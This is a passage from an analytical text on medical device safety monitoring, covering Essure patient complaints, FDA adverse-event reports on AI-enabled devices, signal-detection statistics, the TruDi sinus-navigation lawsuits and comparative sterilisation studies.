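A Facebook group called Essure Problems was a major reason for the voluntary reports made from 2013 to 2015. One of its founders recalled in C-HIT's *Essure Contraceptive Under FDA Review After Public Outcry* that it had 130 members when it began in 2011. Membership reached about 16,000 by 2015 and nearly twice that by 2017.

Type Investigations (2017) describes how one member, Keisha Carney, came to suspect the device. Within months of getting Essure, she was losing hair, bleeding heavily and tired even after sleep, and she had to have a badly infected tooth removed. She did not connect these problems with the implant. After a positive pregnancy test, she searched online and found many posts from women who described the same symptoms and blamed the nickel in the coils. Carney was already so sensitive to nickel that she could not wear her wedding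 ring for more than a few days. Ruth Wilson's doctors suggested that her migraines and weight gain were "in her head", according to Consumer Reports' *Consumers Guide to Essure Birth Control*. She too traced her symptoms to Essure through women on Facebook.

A single doctor could easily have missed the pattern. James Robinson, a gynaecological surgeon in Washington, estimated that he had implanted hundreds of the devices over a decade, and told Type Investigations that no patient had ever come back to him with a complaint. His patients may all have been well, or some may have gone to another doctor, perhaps one who treated their headaches or fatigue and never asked about contraception.

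In 2012 the FDA launched a free mobile app for reporting device problems, and the group adopted it that year to turn its members' stories into official reports. Its representatives also began asking the agency for meetings. Tomes, a former FDA analyst, thought the 2015 hearing on Essure was probably a direct result of their persistence. BuzzFeed News' *These Women Just Met With The FDA Chief* reported that members met the FDA commissioner in 2018 and showed him their own surveys of 476 women who had joined the group since the boxed warning. Only eight of those women said their doctor had told them about the warning.

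Women join such a group because something has gone wrong, so its surveys cannot show how often doctors in general failed to pass on the warning. Its discussions could also spread mistaken explanations. Fatigue, headaches and hair loss are common, and a woman whose fatigue had another cause could reasonably blame her implant after reading the posts. Bayer's director of US medical affairs made a similar point about autoimmune disease, which occurs in women with and without Essure. The group was good at finding possible harms but had no way to tell which ones the device had caused.

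### Social media posts that reached the FDA years late

Much of what women wrote online was not reported to the FDA at the time. Bayer began receiving social media material in November 2016 as part of the litigation, and later told the FDA that some of it described reportable events. On 24 April 2020 the agency granted Bayer a variance under Part 803, an exception to the usual reporting procedure, so the company no longer had to file a separate form for each event in this material. According to Medtech Insight's *Essure* (2020), it could instead send one standard form a month with a spreadsheet giving 26 items of information, such as implant dates and a description of the problem. It also had to analyse the events every quarter.

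Bayer filed ten spreadsheets covering June 2020 to March 2021. They contained 57,802 events: 57,099 serious injuries, 588 malfunctions and 115 deaths. Based on a sample, Bayer maintained that it had already reported many of these events. The FDA found duplicates hard to identify because the posts gave little detail.

Adding these 57,802 events to the 73,678 reports would not give the number of women who complained. Most of the events must be missing from the yearly counts for 2020 and 2021, which total only 19,787, but an unknown number describe women who are already in the database. Some women may also appear several times in the spreadsheets, since Bayer's staff took the events from comment threads.

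Most of the posts with a known date were from 2014 to 2016, when the FDA was deciding whether to hold a hearing and what warning to require. The FDA received the posts only after Essure had left the market. The 30-day reporting limit starts when a company learns of an event, so a woman describing her injury to other patients does not start it.

### What the FDA has received about AI

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI-enabled devices after sale. They linked 823 cleared devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023, little more than one report per device, whereas Essure alone averaged more than 943 reports a month in 2019.

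Babic and colleagues write that more than 98% of the reports concern fewer than five devices, but their breakdown by product type implies a lower figure, since the four largest types account for only 82%. On either figure, most AI-enabled devices have few reports or none. One type, represented by a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples, accounts for 319 reports. Another 275 concern DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app. The makers of these products may report more conscientiously than others, so a high count does not necessarily mean a worse product.

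About 91% of the 943 reports on AI devices describe malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports on devices without AI. Malfunctions are the only category that hospitals have no duty to report. Only two of the 943 reports concern deaths. Both people who died used glucose monitors, and neither family member who called the company blamed the device.

Important details are missing more often than for other devices.

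| Missing detail | AI-enabled devices | Other comparison figure in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Complaints about medical devices in general, not just AI tools, nearly always omit the location. The omission is more harmful for AI tools because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

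Babic and colleagues also think companies miscategorize some events. In January 2019, HeartFlow's software, which assesses blood flow to the heart from scans, gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a further scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, then found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues treat this as over-reporting. But Part 803 counts user error as one way a device may contribute to harm, so HeartFlow seems to have been right to report, and a regulator would want to know if analysts often made that mistake. The weakness is that the category "injury" does not distinguish a faulty algorithm from a human error.

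The Reuters count of at least 1,401 reports covers a later period and a longer list of 1,357 products. The two counts overlap in time, so they cannot be added together. At least 115 of the Reuters reports, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming, but that figure is only a rough guide to AI failures. Someone may write "software" about a frozen screen, or describe a wrong result without using any of the three words.

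Even a report that attributes a failure to an algorithm can be hard to interpret. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implantable heart monitors, which use AI to sort true alerts from false ones, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It said some of the others were problems with how data appeared on screen, but declined to explain each case fully. Nobody outside the company can check its account from the public reports.

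*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy on AI device regulation, found that ten categories of stand-alone software, with 244 authorised devices, had never had an adverse event report or a recall in the United States. They include 83 programs that alert doctors to urgent scans and 32 that look for or assess suspected cancers. Hardian considers three explanations: nobody uses the products, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It favours the last, which is the most plausible because radiologists do use such programs and no image reader is always right.

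Some misses may lawfully go unreported, though. A single miss is not clearly a malfunction if it falls within the error rate stated on the program's label. It may still be reportable if the resulting delay led to a serious injury, because the program may have been a factor, but the manufacturer has to learn about the patient first.

### Why harm from AI seldom becomes a complaint

Women with Essure could search for their device by name online, and an X-ray could show a displaced coil. Carney still took months to suspect the implant, and did so only because she became pregnant.

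A patient who does not know that an algorithm read her scan will not know to search for complaints about it. If it missed a small tumour, she will feel well until the disease advances, and the cancer will then explain her symptoms. Nothing unusual about her illness would lead her to other patients whose scans were read by the same program. Even if she learns that the tumour was visible on the earlier scan, she is likely to blame the radiologist who signed the report.

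The radiologist has little reason to blame the software either. Doctors expect these programs to make mistakes and are supposed to catch them, so a miss can look like the doctor's own error. If a program is wrong often enough to be a nuisance, its users may stop paying attention to it. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore. In their example, nobody regards this as a malfunction or reports it.

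Some faults do not show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues describe a program that assigns a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is clearly wrong, but none of the 100 has grounds for complaint. The same is true of a program that works less well for one ethnic group or age group. To find such faults, someone has to compare many results with what later happened to the patients.

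A rough calculation shows how quickly these obstacles add up. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that an image reader contributes to 1,000 harmful errors in a year. The expected number of reports is

1,000 × (chance that someone notices the harm) × (chance that this person suspects the AI) × (chance that they then file a report).

Each chance applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step. If the chances are 30%, 20% and 10%, the FDA receives six reports. The table shows how the number of reports changes if one or more of these chances change.

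| Invented situation | Harm noticed | AI suspected | Report filed | Reports per 1,000 harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 20% | 10% | 6 |
| A simpler form doubles the filing rate | 30% | 20% | 20% | 12 |
| The hospital tells patients and staff when it uses AI | 30% | 60% | 10% | 18 |
| Everyone who suspects the AI files a report | 30% | 20% | 100% | 60 |
| The hospital routinely compares AI results with later diagnoses | 90% | 90% | 90% | 729 |

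Even if everyone who suspected an error reported it, the FDA would still not hear of 940 of the 1,000 errors. Detection would improve most if hospitals looked for errors without waiting for complaints. This is easier with software than it was with Essure because a hospital can store every output. Some manufacturers already do something similar. According to Hardian, HeartFlow's regular internal reviews lead to reports, including reports of possible missed diagnoses, and the Swedish maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program, has reported its own problems more than 90 times.

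A small number of reports is a poor guide to the amount of harm. By the same calculation, six reports could come from 1,000 harmful errors at the starting rates, or from 100 if everyone who suspected the AI reported it. Publicity or lawsuits can also raise the number of reports when the amount of harm hasn't changed.

### Better reports and their cost

A useful report about an AI tool needs details that would be pointless for a metal coil, including the software version, the data the program received, and the site where it was used. Part 803 already provides for a device identifier that distinguishes the specific version or model, but a nurse may not know which version was running at the time. The input data matters because a poor image or a missing blood test may explain a wrong answer better than a fault in the model. Recording the site could reveal that all the failures came from one hospital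 or one make of scanner. The FDA may not normally disclose which facility sent a report, so this information would help the agency more than outside researchers.

Babic and colleagues also want problem categories that suit the technology. For AI, these could separate a wrong result from an alert that went to the wrong person, or from a correct result that the user misread. The study found only two reports on a platform for monitoring patients remotely, both about emergency alerts that had not reached the intended recipients. No patient was seriously harmed, but another missed alert could cause serious harm, and a ranking by number of reports would still place this product among the safest.

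Each extra field on a report form takes time to fill in. Preparing and submitting a voluntary device report typically takes 40 minutes. A radiologist who found one software error every working day would spend more than three hours a week on forms, and most would soon give up. Under the eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit*, a hospital has to supply only what it reasonably knows and does not have to investigate on the manufacturer's behalf. The manufacturer has to find out the rest, but is not always able to. DarioHealth recorded several attempts to question users who had reported a problem and then refused to help or never replied.

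Software could fill in many of these fields itself. Hardian proposes that each product have a button that lets a doctor report an error with one click, and a direct link to the FDA's reporting system. The program could attach its version, the time and its output, and the doctor would describe what happened to the patient. The hospital would need to control which patient data the report sent outside the hospital. The FDA would also receive many more trivial reports, and a company that made reporting easy would look worse than a competitor that did not.

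Babic and colleagues also suggest independently investigating serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. This would improve the quality of the database but delay reports, so the FDA might hear of a dangerous fault months later than it does now. Manufacturers can already file first and send a supplementary report when they learn more, which seems safer.

Their main proposal relies less on individual complaints. Every quarter, manufacturers would tell the FDA about substantial changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. They would also check its performance across groups of patients. Companies with nothing new to report could skip a quarter. If all 1,614 devices on the September 2026 list needed a report every quarter, the FDA would receive almost 6,500 a year.

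The FDA probably could not read the complaints properly. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI specialists in its main technical unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that a policy unit of around 30 lost about a third of its staff. The health department says the FDA is still recruiting in this field.

Hardian also suggests that hospitals report errors in batches, which could reduce the work for everyone. For example, if a hospital audited 20,000 scans and found 40 serious misses, it could send one report with both numbers. That would take less time than filing 40 separate forms, and it would include the number of scans, which MAUDE does not supply.

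## Deciding when complaints amount to a signal

Forty serious misses could come from a good AI image reader in heavy use or from a bad one that few hospitals have bought. The FDA usually doesn't know how many scans a tool has read, but it still has to decide when reports amount to a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a product may cause harm and justifies investigation. A signal requires much less evidence than a finding that the product caused the harm.

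### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Dividing Essure's 73,678 reports by its estimated 750,000 users does not show that the device harmed about one woman in ten, because neither number is suitable for calculating a rate of harm.

The number of reports differs from the number of women harmed, partly because some reports are duplicates. When the FDA read the 102 Essure reports marked as deaths, it found that 30 of them described 28 adult deaths and 25 described 22 pregnancy losses. Eight gave no indication that anyone had died, and 31 passed on information about deaths from social media or other outlets. The agency could sort out 102 reports by reading them, but finding duplicates among tens of thousands is much harder. In a random sample of 500 reports from 2018, Zou and colleagues found that only 199 gave the date of the event, one of the most useful details for spotting a duplicate.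 Automatic text searches also produce errors. "Death" and its variants appeared 5,558 times in the 4,994 reports that Zou and colleagues collected, mostly in statements that nobody had died or that a death was unrelated to the device.

Calculating a complaint rate requires the number of users. For Essure, that number is only a worldwide estimate, while the reports went to an American agency. For many devices, no public figure exists. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, a study of fasteners that hold grafts inside the aorta, had to rely on the manufacturer's estimate that about 7,000 systems had been used.

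Reports also leave the cause unverified. Pain appears in 40,901 of the Essure reports, headache in 8,772 and fatigue in 7,246. The database also lists 9,838 reports of perforation and 3,207 of a broken or fragmented device. Reports of perforation or breakage are fewer, but they are much stronger evidence that the device caused the problem, because a woman can have headaches without Essure but not a broken coil.

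Publicity or lawsuits can increase the number of reports even when harm has not increased, an effect called stimulated reporting or notoriety bias. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to the statistics of databases of these reports, lists media attention, regulatory warnings and active monitoring projects among the causes of this bias. A regulator that warns the public about a product should therefore expect more reports about it, whether or not the warning was justified. Reports about Essure more than doubled in the year after US sales ended, and nearly all of that year's reports cited litigation.

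The phase II trial had found perforations in 3% of women before Essure was on sale and before anyone had sued, so the later lawsuits are no reason to dismiss the women's injuries as imaginary. In the same year, lawsuits could make such injuries more visible, cause some to be reported more than once, and add complaints with other causes. Bayer was right that the counts exaggerated the growth in harm, but that was not evidence that the device was safe.

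### Comparing the mix of complaints

Without a denominator, analysts can still check whether a particular problem makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. They developed this method, called disproportionality analysis, mainly for drugs. Its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The table gives invented figures for a surgical navigation system.

| | Wrong instrument position | All other problems | Total reports |
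|---|---|---|---|
| System under study | a = 30 | b = 70 | 100 |
| Other navigation systems | c = 90 | d = 810 | 900 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the share for the system under study: a/(a+b) = 30/100 = 0.30.
2. Find the share for the other systems: c/(c+d) = 90/900 = 0.10.
3. Divide the first by the second: PRR = [a/(a+b)]/[c/(c+d)] = 0.30/0.10 = 3.

The share of reports that describe a wrong position is three times as high for this system as for its rivals, but that does not mean wrong positions are three times as common in operations.

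*Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* notes that there is no universally accepted threshold for a signal. That study required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from the counts expected if both groups had the same mix of problems. It is about 34 in this example, so chance is a poor explanation. *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists* used a slightly different rule, which also required a reporting odds ratio (ROR) above 2. The ROR, calculated as ad/bc, compares odds instead of shares and is about 3.9 in this example.

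A major advantage of the PRR is that it doesn't change when every kind of report increases in proportion. If hospitals use the system twice as much and all reports double, a rises from 30 to 60, b rises from 70 to 140, and the PRR is still 3. But if a television programme about wrong positions prompts 60 extra reports of that problem alone, a rises from 30 to 90 and the PRR rises to 5.6 with no change in the product. If the programme is about the same problem in a rival product, c rises and the PRR falls. A product that is worse than its rivals in every respect can also have a PRR of 1 for every problem, if its complaints are divided among problems in the same proportions as theirs.

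The choice of comparison also matters. Essure had no obvious comparator because it had no rival of its type after 2012. Comparing it with all other gynaecological devices would mainly show that complaints about contraceptive implants differ from those about surgical tools.

Some analysts try to remove stimulated reporting by counting only reports from health professionals. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* did this for drugs suspected of causing bone death. The HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil had a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 157.9 across all reports, but lawyers had filed 84.5% of the 7,027 cases. In reports from health professionals alone, the ROR was 6.33. Litigation had apparently inflated the ROR about 25-fold, but the remaining signal was still strong enough to investigate. Removing only the reports coded as coming from lawyers lowered the ROR much less,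 because many of the complaints that lawyers solicit are recorded as consumer reports.

This filter can also remove good evidence. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* found a much weaker hair-loss signal for the chemotherapy drug docetaxel in professionals' reports, and attributed the difference partly to litigation. It also suggested that clinicians may give hair loss less priority than patients do because they concentrate on life-threatening effects. The filter would have badly weakened the signal for Essure, because the women themselves sent most of the early reports and hardly any of the later ones named a physician as the reporter.

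### Testing as the data arrive

A hospital that can count both its scans and its errors can do better than either method by working out how many errors to expect and continually comparing that with the number it observes.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a hospital tests each month's data separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. A sequential test avoids this by setting one threshold for the whole period. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s.

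Suppose that an image reader normally causes two serious misses a month at one hospital, and the hospital wants to know if that rate has doubled. Let E be the number of misses expected so far at the normal rate, and n the number observed. The likelihood ratio is

2ⁿ × e⁻ᴱ

and it measures how much better the data fit a doubled rate than a normal one. The hospital raises the alarm if the ratio ever reaches 20. The results below are invented.

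| Month | Expected so far (E) | Observed so far (n) | Likelihood ratio | Misses needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.7 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 10.2 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 17 | 44 | 16 |

The alarm comes in the fourth month. A threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 20, however long the hospital continues the test, because the likelihood ratio averages 1 across many programs working normally. If more than one in 20 of those programs reached a ratio of 20, the average would have to be higher than 1.

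Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. If the hospital checks monthly and the rate has doubled, a threshold of 20 takes about five months on average to trigger an alarm. A threshold of 100 reduces the chance of a false alarm to 1% but takes about seven months, and the program causes about four more misses in the two additional months. A threshold of 5 takes only about three months, but up to 20% of sound programs would eventually trigger an alarm. Pooling data from several hospitals speeds detection without raising the threshold's false alarm rate. Ten such hospitals would together have about 20 misses in the first month at the expected rate and about 40 at double that rate, and an alarm at the threshold of 20 would require 34.

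The guarantee holds only if the expected number is right and the misses are independent. If the normal rate is three a month, not two, the test will eventually raise an alarm about a program that has not changed. Someone also has to look for misses the same way every month, because a more thorough audit will find more of them, much as publicity produces more reports.

No one could have run this test on the FDA's Essure reports. It would have required the number of women with the implant at each date, the share whose problems reached the agency, and the number who would have had the same pain after laparoscopic sterilisation. The reports about the TruDi Navigation System present the same problem.

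### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in roughly three years before Acclarent added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 in roughly four years afterwards. The rate rose about ninefold, from about 2.7 reports a year to 25. Because the first count is so small, the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 5 to 20, but chance alone cannot account for an increase of that size.

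Growth in use could explain the increase in reports. TruDi was a new product in the first period, and hospitals buy and learn to use such systems gradually. The ratio of reports per year between the two periods is the product of three changes: the change in the number of operations, the change in the chance that a problem is reported, and the change in the number of problems per operation. The hypothetical combinations below all give a ratio of 9.

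| Change in operations per year | Change in chance of a report | Change in problems per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | None | None |
| 3 times | 3 times | None |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| None | None | 9 times |

The device is as safe as before in the first two rows, twice as dangerous in the third, and nine times as dangerous in the fourth.

Public figures do not show which row is closest to the truth. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, put Acclarent's 2022 sales at about $110 million and the growth of its market at 5–6% a year. Market growth at that rate would explain only a small part of the increase, but it is weak evidence of how fast sales of a new product grew. The sales figure also includes Acclarent's balloons for widening sinuses.

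Some increase in reporting is likely too. In September 2023 Acclarent wrote to customers about a fault in the system and asked them to report any adverse reactions or quality problems, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023). The company would have passed any serious reports on to the FDA. The law firm Morgan & Morgan now also advertises free case reviews, in *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, to patients who had unexpected complications after surgery with TruDi. The advertisement mentions an October 2025 recall, so it cannot explain reports from earlier years, but it could inflate future counts.

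The share of reports that involve injuries does little to explain why reports increased. One of the eight earlier reports described an injury, and the later reports describe at least 10 injured people among at least 100 events, which is a similar share. The share would stay the same if the device were used more or its problems were reported more often, but also if it had become less reliable in every respect. One injury in the first period is also too few for a comparison.

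### What the machine learning did

In the AI package, TruSeg identifies anatomy and TruPath plots a path for the surgeon. According to the launch announcement (PR Newswire, 2022), the package would simplify surgical planning and give feedback during navigation.

A different part of the system locates the instruments. According to the FDA's 2023 clearance summary for a later version, which Innolitics reproduces, a pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The system calculates the tip's position from this current and displays it on a scan taken before the operation. The previous version used the same method. In simulated-use tests, the average error was 1.1 mm for the previous version and 1.2 mm for the later version. The FDA required no clinical data.

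Reuters found that most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. If the screen showed an instrument in the wrong place, errors in the magnetic tracking, the calibration or the alignment of the scan with the patient are more obvious explanations than the machine learning. The AI could still have contributed if a surgeon followed a badly drawn path or trusted a wrong anatomical label, or if the update that introduced the AI disrupted other parts of the software.

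The recalls show that wrong positions can have ordinary causes. In March 2019, well before the AI package, Acclarent recalled suction instruments because a calibration fault made the screen show the wrong tip orientation (AI Analytics, *FDA recall Z-0826-2020*, 2020). RegDataLab (2024) lists a July 2024 recall of 265 suction instruments with a similar fault. RegDataLab (2025) lists an October 2025 recall of 1,198 adapters that could make the system less accurate than specified when used with certain patient trackers.

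The September 2023 recall is the most relevant to the dispute over AI. It covered 141 units and involved a curette (a scraping instrument) whose tip could appear in the wrong place. The FDA warned of cerebrospinal fluid leaks, damage to the base of the skull and impaired vision, and listed the cause as "Software Design Change". Machine learning does not appear in the record, and a software change need not involve it.

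### The lawsuits

Both patients who have sued had strokes after the same Fort Worth-area surgeon treated their sinuses with an inflatable balloon. Erin Ralph, who had the operation in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, that a carotid artery was injured and that a clot formed. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough, who had the operation in May 2023, alleges that her carotid artery burst and that she had a stroke the same day.

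Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI as a marketing tool, that the surgeon warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations because a court order protects the supporting material. The surgeon received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

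Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra also denies any causal link between the system or its AI and the alleged injuries. The public reports can neither establish a link nor rule one out. Integra has better access than any outsider to the records that might do either.

Ralph's attempt to get those records shows how little a patient can find out. Before suing, she asked a Texas court to let her question Acclarent under oath so she could learn whether the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation or the device was to blame. The trial court agreed, but an appeals court overturned the order in June 2024, holding that she had not shown why the benefit outweighed the burden on the company (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). Her lawyer had told the trial court that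 surgeons and hospitals had complained of instruments ending up in the wrong places since the AI was introduced. Acclarent's lawyer offered a sworn statement identifying the AI's supplier, which Ralph evidently could not learn from public sources.

Both cases were continuing in February 2026. That month, a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery, apparently Fernihough's, to resolve a dispute about evidence themselves (Mealey's, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns*, 2026).

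### Data that would settle the question

Two strokes among one surgeon's patients are not enough to separate the effects of the device, the technique and bad luck. But the explanations for the rise in reports predict different results in data that the manufacturer and hospitals could collect.

| Data | If use grew | If reporting increased | If the AI made surgery less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per operation | No change | Rise | Rise |
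| Injuries per operation in hospital records | No change | No change | Rise |
| Reports per operation on rival systems without AI | No change | Probably rise, if surgeons report more in general | No change |
| Problems per operation with the AI on and off | Similar | Similar | More with it on |

Hospital records of injuries are the most useful of these, because they do not depend on anyone deciding to complain to the FDA. The last comparison needs care, since surgeons may turn on the AI for their most difficult cases. Comparing hospitals that installed the update on different dates would reduce that problem. Carotid injuries are rare, so investigators would also have to pool data from many hospitals.

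The 108 or more reports do not show that machine learning harmed anyone. But a ninefold rise, several alleged injuries of the same kind and a recall for wrong positions are enough to count as a signal and to justify asking Integra how many operations were done with each software version. The request would take little effort compared with the years of litigation in Texas.

### Who should set the threshold, and when

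Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, argue that health organisations should set thresholds in advance that suit a tool's intended use and local conditions. They propose monitoring at five points, from the data behind a model to harm in patients. For patient harm, a single very serious event, a recurring event or a rate above the agreed tolerance would trigger a response, which could be anything from containing the problem to withdrawing the tool. They leave each organisation to choose the numbers, and acknowledge little evidence that such governance reduces harm.

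The choice of what to measure may matter more than the level of the threshold. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. A hospital with a 5% limit on harmful outputs would have stopped using the tool. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that investigators attributed to the tool. If the hospital had set its limit on patient outcomes instead, it would have kept using the tool. Monitoring outputs gives earlier warning, but many alarms will concern errors that a clinician would have caught.

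The main reason to set the threshold before launch is that everyone involved will later have an interest in whether the complaints count as a signal. As far as the public record shows, the FDA had no preset threshold for Essure. Campaigners could treat each new total of complaints as proof of danger, Bayer could attribute it to lawyers, and neither could point to a figure both had accepted beforehand. Setting the threshold in advance also requires the manufacturer to state an expected error rate and arrange to count uses, both of which any threshold needs.

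Preset thresholds cannot cover harms that nobody has foreseen. In 2002 the FDA might have agreed on a limit for pregnancies or perforations, but probably not for fatigue or hair loss. A company could also treat a threshold as permission to do nothing until complaints reach it. Preset limits should therefore supplement the investigation of unexpected complaints, and one well-documented death should start an inquiry even if the number of complaints is below the limit.

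No single party has all the information needed to set the threshold. The manufacturer knows its test results and how many customers it has, but loses money if complaints reach the threshold. A hospital knows its own patients but may see too few errors to notice a rare fault. For AI-enabled devices, a sensible division would be for the manufacturer to propose the expected rate and the threshold, for the FDA to approve them at authorisation, and for hospitals to add stricter local thresholds if they wish. Software that is not legally a device has no FDA authorisation, so hospitals would have to write the threshold into their contracts.

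### False alarms against delay

Silicone breast implants are an example of a false alarm. *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* recounts how the FDA limited access to them after a 1990 television programme linked them to autoimmune disease. Women had used the implants for nearly three decades, but no monitoring programme existed that could test this link, and no epidemiological study of connective tissue disease in these women appeared before 1994. Medical authorities later judged the evidence for links to connective tissue disease, breast cancer and neurological complaints to be very weak, though this did not rule out other risks, such as rupture. With better data from the start, the FDA could have addressed the main concern without depriving women of a choice for years.

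The costs of the two errors can be compared directly. Let p be the probability that a tool is harmful, H the harm it does each month if so, and B the benefit that patients lose each month if it is sound and the hospital switches it off. Switching it off is the better choice if

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B/(B + H).

Suppose that a sound sepsis alarm saves two lives a month and a faulty one causes six deaths a month. The hospital should switch the alarm off once the probability of a fault exceeds 2/8, or 25%. If nurses can do most of the alarm's work for a few weeks, so that switching off a sound alarm loses only half a life a month, the threshold falls to about 8%. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why lack of proof that a tool is faulty is a poor reason to keep it running.

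For Essure, the balance of risks favoured early action on new insertions. Another method of sterilisation was available, although it had its own surgical risks, and with each month of delay more women received a device that only surgery could remove. A pause in the use of software is easier to reverse. The hospital can hide the output from clinicians while the program continues to score patients, compare the scores with their outcomes, and restore the output if it proves reliable.

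## Testing the signal with a comparative study

A signal does not show whether patients would have had the same problems without the product. For Essure, the obvious comparison was laparoscopic sterilisation. Researchers could make it without waiting for the FDA or Bayer, because hospitals and insurers had been recording both procedures for years.

### Reoperations in New York and France

Mao, Pfeifer and colleagues published *Safety and efficacy of hysteroscopic sterilization compared with laparoscopic sterilization* on 13 October 2015, less than three weeks after the FDA's advisory panel met. They used New York State's hospital and outpatient records to compare 8,048 women who had Essure between 2005 and 2013 with 44,278 who had laparoscopic sterilisation. A grant backed by the FDA funded part of the study.

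Within a year, 2.4% of the women with Essure had another operation, compared with 0.2% of the others. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the odds of reoperation were about ten times as high with Essure (odds ratio 10.16, 95% confidence interval 7.47 to 13.81). Essure led to about 21 more reoperations per 1,000 women. The odds of injury during the procedure, such as bleeding or an accidental puncture, were about a third as high with Essure.

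The study counted only repeated sterilisation procedures as reoperations. Mao and colleagues attributed the excess reoperations to complications such as coils that had moved, since pregnancies were about equally common in both groups. Another explanation is that many of these women never had two working inserts. A woman whose three-month test showed an open tube could have it closed before she became pregnant. Mao and colleagues acknowledged that these tests may have revealed more failures. They could not study pelvic pain or altered periods, because women seldom go to hospital for either.

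A French study covered more of the complaints. Bouillon, Bertrand and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Hysteroscopic vs Laparoscopic Sterilization With Procedural, Gynecological, and Medical Outcomes*, used national hospital and insurance data on 71,303 women who had Essure between 2010 and 2014 and 34,054 who had laparoscopic sterilisation. Four of the six researchers worked for ANSM, the French agency that regulates medicines and health products.

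The women had not chosen their procedure at random, so the researchers used a method called inverse probability weighting. They estimated each woman's chance of getting Essure from her circumstances, such as her income, health and hospital. Suppose 100 similar women each had an 80% chance, and 80 had Essure and 20 had laparoscopic sterilisation. Each of the 80 then counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each of the 20 counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, so each group counts as 100 women. The method removes bias from recorded characteristics but not from unrecorded ones.

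The first-year results, before weighting, were these.

| Outcome | Essure | Laparoscopic |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical complication during the hospital stay | 0.13% | 0.78% |
| Any gynaecological reoperation | 5.65% | 1.76% |
| Second sterilisation procedure | 4.10% | 0.16% |
| Hysterectomy | 0.43% | 0.81% |
| Autoimmune disease | 0.55% | 0.58% |
| Allergy | 13.15% | 13.78% |
| Antidepressant use | 10.63% | 11.86% |

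The gaps in reoperations and in second sterilisations are both 3.9 percentage points, so nearly all the extra surgery in the first year seems to have been a second attempt at sterilisation rather than treatment for an illness caused by the coils. By the third year, 9.04% of the Essure group and 5.81% of the laparoscopic group had had a reoperation, a smaller relative difference than in the first year.

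The same data are the best evidence against Essure causing some of the general symptoms that women reported. After weighting, the risk of autoimmune disease in the first year was the same in both groups (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.80 to 1.25), which makes an increase of more than a quarter unlikely. Thyroid disorders and allergies did not differ significantly either. Women with Essure were about 9% more likely to use migraine medicines, but a difference that small can easily arise by chance when a study compares so many outcomes.

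Bouillon and colleagues measured pain and fatigue only indirectly, through prescriptions, doctor's visits and sick leave. A woman who bought her own painkillers and kept working would have appeared healthy in these data. An average over 71,303 women can also hide a reaction in a small group, such as women sensitive to nickel. Follow-up stopped at three years, and only half the women reached that point. But in the American reports of removals, the average time from implantation to removal was about four and a half years.

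### Pregnancy after Essure

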